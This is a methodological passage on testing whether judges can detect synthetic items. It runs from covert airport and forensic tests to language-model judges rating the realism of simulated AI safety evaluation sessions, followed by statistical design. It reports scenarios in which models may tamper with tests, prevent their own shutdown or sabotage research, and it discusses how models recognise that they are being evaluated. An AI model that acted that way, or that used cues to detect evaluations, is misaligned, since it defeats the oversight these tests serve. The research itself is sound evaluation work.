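Inserting a synthetic item without telling the judge can measure whether suspicion arises on its own, which an announced test cannot do because the announcement itself makes the judge suspicious. Developers have the same aim when they count how often an AI model remarks, unprompted, that it may be under evaluation. A count of such remarks combines three steps, since the judge has to notice something, attribute it to AI and decide to mention it. Malinka and colleagues' design partly separates these steps by waiting for a remark, then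 asking about anything unusual, and only then revealing the deepfake. An evaluator who adds a group that receives five genuine messages can also tell how many of the early answers are false alarms.

### Covert tests in airports and crime laboratories

Airport security routinely uses covert insertion. Threat image projection software adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. After the screener reports the threat or lets the bag pass, the system reveals that the threat was a test.

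Real bombs are so rare that no airport could estimate its screeners' hit rate from them. Suppose the software adds a threat to one bag in 50. A screener who checks 25,000 bags then faces 500 projected threats, enough to estimate a hit rate of 80% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. But the test also changes the behaviour it measures. Screeners see threats more often and find out when they have missed one, and both should make them more willing to report the next one. Screeners who learn to recognise projected images may also do better on these than on real threats.

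Undercover inspections avoid some of these problems. In 2015, American investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners in its discussion of rare targets. But rarity cannot fully explain the undercover result, because some of the failures involved searches of people rather than X-ray images.

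Crime laboratories use mock cases in a similar way. In an ordinary proficiency test, analysts know they are being tested and may take more care than usual. In a blind test, the mock case arrives as routine work. A Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found that only about 10% of publicly funded crime laboratories in the United States used blind tests in 2014.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has one of the largest blind testing programmes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that its quality staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. They had not been asked to judge authenticity, but they still detected about one mock sample in twenty. The quality staff had studied how evidence normally reached each section so that the mock cases would look like the rest.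 This is the same problem as choosing fillers for a lineup, except that the fillers are whatever cases come in.

### Is it fair to the judges and everyone else?

Covert tests deceive the judge, who cannot consent to a test without learning that it exists. Malinka and colleagues addressed this by using a harmless cover story, explaining the test fully afterwards and providing links to information about deepfakes. They also submitted their plan to their institution's equivalent of an ethics board, which required no further action. Lewis and colleagues likewise told everyone who had seen the deepfake which video it was.

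Explanations also have side effects. Malinka and colleagues' participants rated their confidence in spotting deepfakes at 2.3 out of 5 before the reveal and 2.9 afterwards, although almost none had recognised the deepfake unprompted. By the second rating, most had found it, but only once they knew it was there, which is a much easier task. A good explanation should therefore include the judge's result from before the reveal.

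Workplaces can ask for consent in advance by announcing that tests will occur without saying when. Screeners and forensic analysts work under this arrangement. It is more honest, but it partly defeats the purpose of covert insertion, because people who know that tests occur have some reason to be suspicious every day.

Another objection is that a suspicious marker may accuse a real student who never agreed to take part. Even a mistaken suspicion does harm. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reviews evidence that people trust a writer less once they suspect AI involvement, even though most cannot reliably tell AI text from human text.

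Writers accused of using AI may have no way to prove they didn't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines online reviews by readers who suspect a book is AI-generated, and finds that the term is becoming a general complaint about formulaic writing. Some reviewers took poor grammar and editing as evidence of AI, while experienced AI users in another study took flawless grammar as evidence. Authors who write about AI attract suspicion because of their topic. An examiner who learns that AI-written exam scripts went undetected last year could become just as ready to accuse real students, as the hospital staff in Rosenhan's study reportedly did with real patients.

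The evaluator can limit this harm by treating a judge's suspicion of a genuine item as data about the judge. Nobody should act on that suspicion against a student or customer without independent evidence. If the judge normally reports suspicions to someone with power over the person accused, the recipient needs to know that a test is running.

The synthetic items can also affect real decisions. A script by an invented student could shift the average that examiners use to adjust grades, a mock fingerprint could end up in a police database, and a fake review could persuade someone to buy a kettle. The usual safeguard is to have someone outside the test keep a list of the synthetic items and remove them before anyone acts on the results. For the kettle review, the evaluator can avoid the problem by building a copy of the shop's page and asking volunteers to choose a kettle that they will not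 have to buy.

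## Do language-model judges give the same verdict in every design?

Language-model judges usually rank kinds of simulated session in the same order across designs, but their ratings of how realistic each kind is often differ. A judge may clearly rate a simulated session as synthetic on its own, yet pick it over real sessions in a large share of pairs. The session's pairwise score also depends on the order of the two sessions, the judge and the real sessions it is compared with.

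### From pairs to a win rate

The simulated sessions in these studies mostly come from Petri, an openly available tool for safety tests. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the commands that the model under test runs. Kissane and colleagues calculated a simulated session's realism win rate by pairing the session with each real session in a fixed collection and asking the judge which was more realistic. A simulated session judged more realistic in 5 of 25 pairs would have a win rate of 20%.

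They tried this on five scenarios in which a user asks a model to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no honest fix can pass. The real sessions were 25 of the first author's own with Claude Code. When the auditor invented everything, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the simulated session as more realistic in 4.6% of pairs. When the auditor could use real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%. By the usual conversion, d′ fell from 2.4 to 0.6. The more realistic sessions did not significantly change how often the model under test tampered with the tests.

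Kissane and colleagues preferred win rates to standalone ratings for two reasons. The ratings clustered at a few values, so a modest improvement in a simulation might not show up. The judge also raised false alarms on real sessions.

Neither reason is decisive. A rating is one number from 0 to 10, while a win rate averages 25 verdicts, so some of the win rate's smoothness comes from the averaging. An evaluator can measure false alarms by having the judge rate real sessions too, just as with human judges. The standalone ratings also rose when the auditor had real resources, so the two measures agreed on the main result.

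### Two questions about the same sessions

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used both designs on the same data in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*. They collected real Claude Code sessions from staff at their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They had a language model summarise the tasks, then simulated the same tasks with an improved version of Petri, so a judge could not identify the simulations by subject alone.

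In the pairwise version, the researchers gave the judge a real and a simulated session in random order and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. In the standalone version, they loaded one session into the judge's context, as if the judge had just taken part in it, and asked whether the session had been an evaluation. This setup puts the judge closer to the position of a model under test than rating someone else's transcript would.

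On ordinary tasks, the simulations appeared hard to recognise in both designs. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 had the best pairwise accuracy, at 62%, which is a d′ of about 0.4. Most models scored below 50%, so they mistook the simulated session for the real one more often than not. With the after-the-fact question, models labelled simulated sessions as evaluations about as often as real ones.

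In both designs, models could also recognise the institute's safety tests, in which they had an opportunity to sabotage research. They often pointed to the high stakes. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness and distinguish it from environment-driven awareness, which comes from flaws in the simulation such as implausible command results.

The scores below 50% may reflect judges favouring their own style rather than convincing simulations. The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of language models that judge answers in several languages, found that judges favoured related models by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve combinations. However, Kissane and colleagues found no notable effect on win rates when they changed the model inside the simulated session and kept the same judge.

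### When the order changes the answer

Menon challenged the realism win rate in a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The experiment used ten simulated programming sessions. In five, the model came across information showing that it was about to be shut down, and in the other five, that someone was monitoring its actions. Menon compared each session with ten real conversations from WildChat, in both orders and three times per order, for 300 comparisons for each of the two scenarios.

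The judges favoured whichever session came second. Moving the simulated session from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one session "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but judged the same session genuine when it came second.

Sonnet 4.5 was probably more biased toward the second position than Opus 4.5, but not by the factor of four or five that the percentages suggest. Much of the difference comes from the percentage scale, because Opus 4.5's win rates were close to zero, where even a strong bias can add only a few points. If a session wins 2.5% of the time in first place and 11.5% in second, the equal-variance model implies that the second position adds 0.54 standard deviations to how realistic the session seems. For a session that wins 30% of the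 time in first place and 60% in second, the gap is 30 points instead of nine, but the effect is almost the same, at 0.55. Menon's results are consistent with an effect of about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations for Opus 4.5 and 0.55 to 1.1 for Sonnet 4.5.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that language models judging quality contradict themselves mostly on pairs of nearly equal items, so their inconsistency is a poor measure of how well they can judge. In realism tests, position bias will therefore seem to get worse as simulations improve, even if the judge stays the same.

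### Why did pairs make the sessions look more realistic?

Menon also had the same judges rate each session by itself three times, from 0 to 10, and averaged the ratings. Every real session had a higher average than every simulated one, so if the judges had picked the session with the higher average in each pair, the simulated sessions would have won 0% of the time. When the judges compared the sessions in pairs, with the order balanced, the simulated sessions won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Menon concludes that pairwise win rates often overstate realism.

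However, the comparison is uneven because it sets an average of three ratings against single pairwise verdicts. If a judge's impression of a session varies between runs, averaging removes some of that variation from the ratings. The judge would then make more mistakes in pairs even without a bias towards simulated sessions.

The size of this effect has a limit. Averaging three independent ratings divides the standard deviation of the random variation by √3, or about 1.73. It therefore multiplies d′ by at most 1.73, and by less if some of the variation comes from lasting differences between sessions. Applying the maximum to the observed win rates gives the following figures, which are new calculations:

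| Judge | Observed win rate in pairs | Lowest win rate that averaging could explain | Win rate from averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 41% | 0% |

Averaging could explain the whole gap for Opus 4.5. Each scenario had only 50 pairings of a simulated and a real session, so at a true win rate of 0.5% the most likely number of wins is zero. For Sonnet 4.5, averaging explains at most part of the gap. Correcting for position bias as well lowers the 16% to between 9% and 13% but barely changes the 41%.

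Lower sensitivity, rather than a bias in favour of simulated sessions, could explain the rest of Sonnet 4.5's gap. If a judge is less able to tell simulated sessions from genuine ones when it sees them in pairs, win rates will move closer to 50%, making the simulated sessions look more realistic. Sonnet 4.5 had the same 2,000 tokens for reasoning whether it read one session or two, so it may have examined each session in a pair less carefully. Menon also observes that the models became less certain when a second session was present.

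Menon could test the averaging explanation with the existing data by predicting win rates from single ratings instead of averages, and by taking the majority of the repeated verdicts on each pair. More real sessions would also help, because with only ten, one unusually convincing or unconvincing conversation can move the win rate by up to ten percentage points.

The two studies also got different results from standalone ratings. Menon's judges separated real from simulated sessions perfectly, but Kissane and colleagues' judge mistook some real sessions for tests. Menon's real sessions all concerned complex technical tasks, whereas some of Kissane and colleagues' involved harmful requests or vulnerable users, which Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat as suspicious. How trustworthy standalone ratings seem therefore depends partly on which real sessions the evaluator chooses.

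### How often would a real session win?

A perfectly realistic simulation would win half of its pairs only if the real session it imitates would also win half. In Kissane and colleagues' comparisons, real conversations with harmful requests tended to lose to ordinary ones, so a perfect imitation of one would lose as often.

To set a genuine-against-genuine baseline, the evaluator runs real sessions of the kind the test imitates through the same comparisons and uses their win rate as the target. If real harmful conversations win 25% of the time, simulated ones that win 25% of the time are already as convincing to that judge as real ones.

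Low scores on high-stakes tests are hard to interpret without a baseline. Kissane and colleagues ran a scenario in which a model learns that it will soon be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The scenario's win rate was close to 0%, even when the auditor had real resources. A more detailed and plausible scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources to that scenario raised it to 19.3%. The remaining shortfall could come from flaws in the simulation or from the judge's bias against dramatic events. Real sessions with a shutdown threat might separate the two causes, but such sessions are presumably rare.

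*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* used the original session behind each simulation as its baseline. The researchers cut a real programming session partway through and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. A judge then compared the result with 30 other real sessions, and also compared the original, uncut session with the same 30. Ten of the 30 contained misconduct by the AI agent, so that misconduct alone would not identify the simulations.

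The original sessions won 43% of their pairs and the continuations 42%. On average, the continuations did 1.2 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.5 points better. The continuations fell about eight points short of the assumed target of 50%, and the originals about seven. Cutting the sessions in each comparison to the same number of turns made little difference (45% for originals and 44% for continuations).

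Simulations that the auditor built from scratch won 29% of their comparisons. That is a d′ of 0.78 measured against 50%, but only 0.53 measured against the ten original sessions. The original sessions are a less exact baseline for these simulations, which were not derived from them.

The close match between continuations and originals is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. The two share a real beginning, which may make up most of the text, so the judge could overlook an artificial ending. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also both auditor and judge, and a stronger judge might have noticed more. Still, this judge found the sessions no less realistic with the new endings, which is useful to an evaluator who plans to test models by continuing real sessions.

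### Choosing the more realistic action

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's verdicts to build better simulations. The auditor drafts its next action, a copy of the model being tested criticises whatever looks artificial, and the auditor revises the draft. A judge then decides which version to keep.

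The researchers compared three ways of deciding, each with four rounds of revision. In the pairwise design, the judge saw both versions and picked the one that seemed to come from real use. In the first standalone design, the judge classified each version separately as a test or real use, and the researchers used the probability it assigned to its answer. In the second, the judge wrote down a probability itself.

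With Sonnet 4.6, the finished sessions had a win rate of 12% without revision, 30% with pairwise selection, 29% with the model's internal probabilities and 37% with written probabilities. The test covered only 50 scenarios, so the differences between the three methods may be due to chance.

Pairwise and standalone verdicts were therefore about equally useful for this purpose, though they may still have disagreed often. Choosing among several unrevised drafts barely improved realism, so most of the benefit seems to have come from criticism and revision. If a revised action is nearly always better than the draft, even a mediocre method of choosing between them is good enough.

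### Do the win rates fit together?

The same study allows a stricter check of whether pairwise verdicts are consistent with one another. Ahlqvist and colleagues also developed DISH, which runs the model under test inside a real coding program such as Claude Code. They compared ordinary Petri sessions with real ones, DISH sessions with real ones, and the two kinds of simulation with each other.

Under the equal-variance model, the win rates against real sessions predict the direct comparison:

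predicted share of pairs won by DISH = Φ[z(DISH win rate) − z(Petri win rate)]

The predictions in this table are new calculations:

| Model (under test and as judge) | Petri against real | DISH against real | DISH against Petri, predicted | DISH against Petri, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 70% | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | 61% | 62% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 57% | 67% |
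| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 67% | 69% |

The predictions are within two points for three models and within ten for the other two. That is close, given that rounding a win rate of 1% or 2% can shift a prediction by several points. The check covers only pairs, so it does not resolve the conflict between pairs and standalone ratings. It also shows that win rates of 2% and 3% can hide a difference that is clear in a direct comparison.

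The choice of judge matters much more than these differences. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, each model judged the sessions in which it had taken part. Haiku 4.5 judged the unrevised simulated sessions more realistic than real use in 66% of comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 in 12% and Opus 4.7 in 3%. These win rates correspond to d′ values of −0.6, 1.7 and 2.7. A win rate therefore depends on both the simulation and the judge, so evaluators cannot compare win rates from studies with different judges.

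Comparisons made by the same judge are more dependable. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's sessions, the win rates changed, but both DISH and revision still improved realism. Moving the system prompt within the transcript also changed the win rates, especially with Opus 4.7, but DISH kept its advantage.

Judges seem to be more sensitive when they compare two sessions on the same task. Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated 50 real programming tasks and compared each simulation with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither DISH nor revision alone reached a 20% win rate. When they compared the same simulations with all 50 real sessions regardless of task, the better method reached 33% for Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for Opus 4.8. Two sessions on the same task have fewer irrelevant differences for the judge to weigh.

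### Are judges more superficial when they compare?

Most research on language-model judges concerns the quality of answers, not whether they are synthetic. It is still relevant because a judge that rates long or confident answers higher may also use length or confidence to decide which answers are genuine.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that language models favour wordy and authoritative answers more strongly when comparing two answers directly than when scoring each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested this by adding assertive, wordy or flattering language to answers and asking judges to consider only whether the answers followed instructions. The additions reversed pairwise preferences more often than they changed the order of standalone scores. When two answers were designed to be equally good, judges tended to pick a winner when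 comparing them, but often gave them the same score when rating each one separately.

Some of this stability may come from coarse scores. A judge with a slight bias toward wordy answers can give a wordy answer and a concise one the same 4 out of 5, but that bias may decide the verdict when the two are compared as a pair. In realism tests, this sensitivity to small differences is useful if the difference is a real sign of simulation, and harmful if it is only one of tone or length. *PRIMEAPE* reports a length bias of 9.1 percentage points when one answer is at least twice as long as the other, and essentially none when the lengths differ by less than a quarter.

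The best evidence in favour of pairs comes from Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, an analysis of 350,000 judgments. Anand asked how reliably a single judge can rank AI systems if the number of test questions is unlimited. More questions average out differences between questions, but not a judge's own preference for certain systems. The highest reliability that one judge can reach is therefore:

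ceiling = S / (S + J)

Here S is the variance between systems, and J is the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, standalone scores from 0 to 5 had a ceiling of 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 with the six most modern ones. With pairwise comparisons, the ceiling rose to 0.986, close to the maximum of 1.

Pairwise comparison can make judges agree more and still amplify superficial preferences. If every judge prefers confident answers, they will all pick the same winner, and J will be close to zero. High agreement therefore shows that another judge would probably give the same verdict, but not that the verdict is right. In realism tests, several models might all mistake drama for a sign of a test, and adding more such models as judges would not reveal the error.

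### Which position do judges favour?

Anand's pairs had a position bias too, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is more than the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates. Menon's judges favoured the second position, and the direction also varied across other studies.

In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. This bias was weakest when they judged how natural an answer sounded, the criterion closest to realism. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a test of models that compare voice recordings, one model consistently favoured the first recording and another the second. The largest gap in accuracy between the two orders was 29.4 points.

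The layout of the instructions can also matter. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models compare two summaries of an article. In seven of eight tests, the models were more biased towards the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a model's position bias once and apply the same correction to every test.

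Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall figure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with no overall bias. But repeated runs showed significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions.

Balancing the order helps only if the evaluator counts the verdicts from both orders. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND THE BENCHMARK*, had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash find the synthetic clip in pairs of real and cloned speech. They ran both orders but used only the order with the real clip first when reporting how often clones fooled the judge. For one speech system, that rate was 26%, and the two orders gave different verdicts on 43% of pairs. The rate in the other order could have been from 17% to 69%.

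Gemini was also a poor substitute for human listeners. With the most convincing voice system, clones fooled people in 27% or 36% of pairs, depending on the cloning method, but Gemini was wrong in only 11% or 12%. When a clone fooled a person, Gemini made the same mistake at most 16.7% of the time.

Standalone judgments also have position effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that scores depend on the order in which the instructions list the possible scores and the criteria. When judges scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. A realism rating with only one criterion avoids this effect, but the order of the possible scores could still affect it.

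### What happens in longer lists?

Evidence on lists of three or more items is sparse and inconsistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports earlier findings that lists amplify position bias and make it harder to correct, because a list can be arranged in so many orders. A pair has two possible orders, a list of five has 120, and a list of ten has more than 3.6 million.

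*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) found a strong position bias in preliminary tests in which models ranked lists of texts by humour or persuasiveness. Depending on the task, a Qwen model ranked the first text last in 4% to 73% of cases, and a Llama model did so in 13% to 39%. If the lists had five texts, an unbiased judge would rank the first text last about 20% of the time, so the same model could be biased against the first text in one task and in favour of it in another.

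*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found much less position bias in 15,000 rankings of five answers. Answers ranked first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, depending on their position, compared with the 20% expected without bias.

Even that narrow range represents more bias than it appears to. Under the equal-variance model, it corresponds to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations between the best and worst positions if the answers are about equally good. In a pair of equally convincing items, the same difference would produce a gap of about 9 percentage points between the two orders. Like accuracy, position effects in lists and pairs need to be converted to a common scale before anyone can say which design is more biased.

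None of these lists contained one simulated session among real ones. Kissane and colleagues tried that design but did not report how often the judge identified the simulated session in each position. The bias could well be stronger with long transcripts than with short answers, since the judge has to process far more text. An evaluator can balance the position of the simulated session by using one order for each place in the list, or five orders for a list of five. The order of the real sessions can still affect the verdict, so the evaluator also has to shuffle those.

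## How should such a test be built and analysed?

Suppose a company wants to test its support chatbot on simulated customers. It has 40 customer messages written by a language model and 400 real ones, and an evaluator wants to know whether people can tell the two kinds apart. The budget pays 20 judges to read 16 messages each, or 320 readings in all. With that number of readings, single messages and pairs are about equally good at revealing a difference, and arrays of four are somewhat worse. The choice of design also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, and a careless analysis can do more harm than choosing the wrong design.

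### One budget, three versions

The evaluator first runs the mock-witness test and the simple-rule baselines on the materials. The evaluator should also remove any names, dates and order numbers that could reveal whether a message is synthetic. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) similarly recommend removing or standardising axis labels, text and legends when statisticians ask people to compare plots.

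In the standalone version, each judge reads eight synthetic and eight genuine messages. In the pairwise version, each judge sees eight pairs, and in the array version, each sees four arrays of four messages. No judge sees the same message twice, and no genuine message has to appear twice in the whole study.

The figures in the table are new calculations from the equal-variance model. They assume a d′ of 0.5, independent trials, a neutral criterion for single messages and a one-sided test at the 5% level. Power is the chance that the study finds a significant difference.

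| | Single messages | Pairs | Arrays of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 320 | 160 | 80 |
| Appearances of each synthetic message | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Genuine messages used | 160 | 160 | 240 |
| Accuracy by guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expected accuracy | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| Correct answers needed for significance | 176 | 91 | 27 |
| Power | 97% | 97% | 87% |

To match the power of the pairs, the evaluator would need about 130 arrays, or 530 messages read instead of 320.

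### Which design suits which aim?

To show that a difference exists, pairs are the best default, because they match single messages in power and avoid criterion bias.

Arrays are worth considering if synthetic messages are scarce but judges have ample time to read. Suppose each of the 40 synthetic messages can appear only once. Forty pairs would then detect a d′ of 0.5 only about half of the time, and so would 40 arrays of four with a single choice. If the judges ranked all four messages from most to least suspicious, power would rise to about 77%.

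To rank generators, the evaluator should compare their messages with each other rather than with real customers' messages. For two generators of similar quality, direct comparison needs only a quarter as many trials to measure the difference between them with the same precision. Every direct trial measures that difference, whereas comparing each generator with real customers splits the trials between two scores, and the errors of both add up. With eight generators, direct comparison still needs less than half as many trials.

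Comparing messages from two generators directly shows which generator is more convincing, but not whether either is convincing. The evaluator can fix this by including genuine messages as another competitor. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did this with pictures. In that study, 24 people each made 200 comparisons between pictures from eight generators and two sets of real photographs, choosing the picture with the more realistic surface texture. The study ranked the sources by win rate and with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of the comparisons. Both methods put the real photographs on top and ranked the generators in nearly the same order.

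The question has to fit the pairs. A judge who sees two synthetic messages can't sensibly answer "Which one is synthetic?", but can say which seems more likely to have come from a customer.

To estimate how often synthetic messages would pass as genuine in ordinary use, the evaluator should reproduce its conditions. If support staff read one message at a time, the judges should too, with a realistic share of synthetic messages and no more warning than staff would normally get. If staff see a full inbox, showing judges several messages at once makes sense, but they must be free to flag none.

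This aim requires many readings. If the evaluator shuffles all 440 messages together, one in eleven is synthetic, so 320 readings yield only about 29 verdicts on synthetic messages. If 60% of those pass, the standard error is nine percentage points. Reducing it to five would take more than 1,000 readings. The evaluator also needs the pass rate of the genuine messages, since staff may doubt those too.

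### Hiding a plot among plots

Statisticians have a version of the embedded design with its own method for calculating significance. People easily see patterns in random data, so an analyst who notices a cluster or a curve in a plot can't be sure it means anything. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed hiding the plot among others that show what the data would look like with no pattern. They called this the lineup protocol, after the police lineup.

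The idea has been traced to 1954, when astronomers and statisticians simulated a photographic plate with about 2,700 invented galaxies and compared it with a real plate. They wanted to test whether a theory of how galaxies cluster produced realistic skies.

Cook (2015) gives a more recent example in *Data Visualization*. Biologists had measured gene activity in 48 wasps of four types, and a plot of 40 randomly chosen measurements seemed to separate the types neatly. Statisticians made comparison plots by randomly shuffling the wasps' type labels, then searching for the view that best separated the groups, as for the original plot. The real plot looked no different from the shuffled ones. With so many measurements and so few wasps, even meaningless groups can look separate.

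In the standard protocol, a computer creates 19 plots under the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real pattern. It puts the real plot at a random position among them, and a viewer who has not seen it picks the plot that differs most. If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is just another random plot, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice therefore gives a p-value of 0.05, or 1/m for m plots in total.

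Viewers look for any difference, because any visible difference is evidence against the null hypothesis. An evaluator who wants to know whether judges recognise AI has to ask them to identify the synthetic item instead, to discourage them from just picking the odd one out.

Analysts can also test themselves, but only once, because after they learn the answer they will probably remember quirks of the real plot and recognise it again. For the same reason, a judge who has learned which customer message was synthetic can't take part in another trial with that message.

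Buja and colleagues also gave a calculation for several viewers, which Majumder, Hofmann and Cook developed into a formal test in 2013. If K viewers choose independently and k of them pick the real plot, the p-value is the chance of at least k correct guesses:

p = Σ C(K, i) × (1/m)ⁱ × (1 − 1/m)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to K

C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers from K. With 20 plots and five viewers, two correct choices give a p-value of 0.023 and three give 0.001.

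### When the judges share an array

The binomial calculation overstates the evidence when every viewer sees the same plots, because it treats their choices as independent. One plot may stand out by chance, perhaps because it has a stray point in a corner. If that plot is the real one, many viewers will pick it even though the data contain no pattern.

VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, allow for this by letting plots differ in visual interest. Each plot has its own probability of attracting a viewer, and these probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe random shares that add up to one. The number of viewers who pick the real plot then has a beta-binomial distribution. Loy (2018), in *A Discussion of Visual Inference*, gives the formula for N viewers:

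P(X = x) = C(N, x) × B(x + α, N − x + (m − 1)α) / B(α, (m − 1)α)

B is the beta function, which most statistics software includes. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities from the observed number of correct choices up to N. α describes how evenly the plots attract attention. If α is very large, all plots are equally interesting and the formula gives the same answer as the binomial. If α is small, one or two plots attract most of the choices.

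The correction makes a large difference. Suppose ten judges see the same array of four customer messages and six pick the synthetic one. The binomial p-value is 0.02. The corrected p-value is 0.12 with α = 1, which treats every possible division of attention as equally likely. Recruiting more judges hardly helps. If 600 out of 1,000 pick the synthetic message, the corrected p-value is still 0.06. Those judgments show beyond doubt that this message stands out from these three fillers, but any one of four messages may stand out by chance. If each of the ten judges instead sees a different array, with its own synthetic message and fillers, six correct choices give a p-value of 0.02.

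In a lineup described in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 viewers picked the real plot. The binomial formula for 20 plots gives a p-value of about 0.001. The published value, which accounts for viewers seeing the same array, is 0.017, and the beta-binomial formula with α = 1 gives 0.066. Because the conclusion depends on α, the evaluator should estimate it rather than assume it. The evaluator could do this by showing judges arrays that contain only genuine messages, asking them to pick one anyway, and measuring how unevenly their choices fall.

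### Judges, messages and fillers in one model

In the company's study, the judges see many different arrays, but their verdicts are still clustered. Four judges assess each synthetic message in the pairwise version, and each judge gives eight verdicts. Verdicts on the same message or from the same judge tend to agree, because some messages are unusually clumsy and some judges are unusually perceptive.

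Suppose the correlation is 0.10 between two verdicts on the same synthetic message and 0.05 between two verdicts from the same judge. The variance of the overall score then grows by this factor:

1 + (verdicts per message − 1) × 0.10 + (verdicts per judge − 1) × 0.05

For pairs, the factor is 1 + 0.30 + 0.35 = 1.65, so the 160 trials carry as much information as 97 independent ones. An ordinary binomial test at the 5% level would find a difference about 10% of the time when there is none on average. A correct test has a power of about 87% instead of 97%. In arrays of four, each message gets only two verdicts and each judge gives only four, so the factor is 1.25 and power falls from 87% to about 81%. The advantage of pairs shrinks because they collect more verdicts from the same judges about the same messages.

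*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much precision can be lost when judgments are not independent. The researchers trained language models to imitate individual chatbot and Reddit users. People read a user's earlier messages and then chose which of two replies the real user had written. Each model received 600 judgments in each setting, six for each of 100 users. If those judgments had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have been ±4.0 percentage points. The published intervals range from ±4.5 to ±6.1, so the 600 judgments gave only as much precision as about 260 to 470 independent ones. To compare models, the researchers used tests that treat the user, rather than the individual judgment, as the unit of analysis.

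A mixed-effects model handles all the clusters at once. For pairs, a simple version is:

z(probability of a correct answer) = (d′ + judge + synthetic message − genuine message) / √2

The last three terms are random effects, which describe how far a particular judge or message departs from the average. A judge with a positive value is more perceptive than average. A genuine message with a positive value seems more artificial than average and makes the choice harder. An evaluator who shows each genuine message only once can't estimate its effect separately, but can omit that term because no two trials share a genuine message.

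Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, fitted a similar model to data from an experiment by Reda and Szafir. The 59 participants looked for an odd plot among four and could answer that there was no difference. Two of them had similar sensitivity for most colour schemes, but one was much more willing than the other to report a difference. Long and Kay also found that calculating d′ from pooled answers consistently gave lower values than the model did.

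The analysis of the plot study included random effects for people but not for plots. It also counted any choice as a "yes", so a participant who noticed a difference but picked the wrong plot still scored a hit. The resulting d′ measures how well people could tell that an odd plot was present, not how well they could find it. An evaluator should record which message the judge picked and report separately how well judges detect that a synthetic message is present and how well they identify it.

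If a mixed-effects model is impractical, the evaluator can average the verdicts on each synthetic message and analyse the 40 averages, then do the same with the 20 judges. If the two analyses disagree, it is safer to rely on the less certain one.

More judges can't make up for too few synthetic messages. If accuracy varies across messages with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test with 40 synthetic messages has a standard error of at least 15/√40, or 2.4 points, for the generator as a whole, however many judges take part.

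### How close to chance is close enough?

Suppose the judges find the synthetic message in 26 of the 80 arrays, one fewer than significance requires. This result would not show that the messages are indistinguishable from real ones. Even if the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 22% to 43%, which corresponds to a d′ between about −0.1 and 0.6. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with a larger difference than the study was designed to detect.

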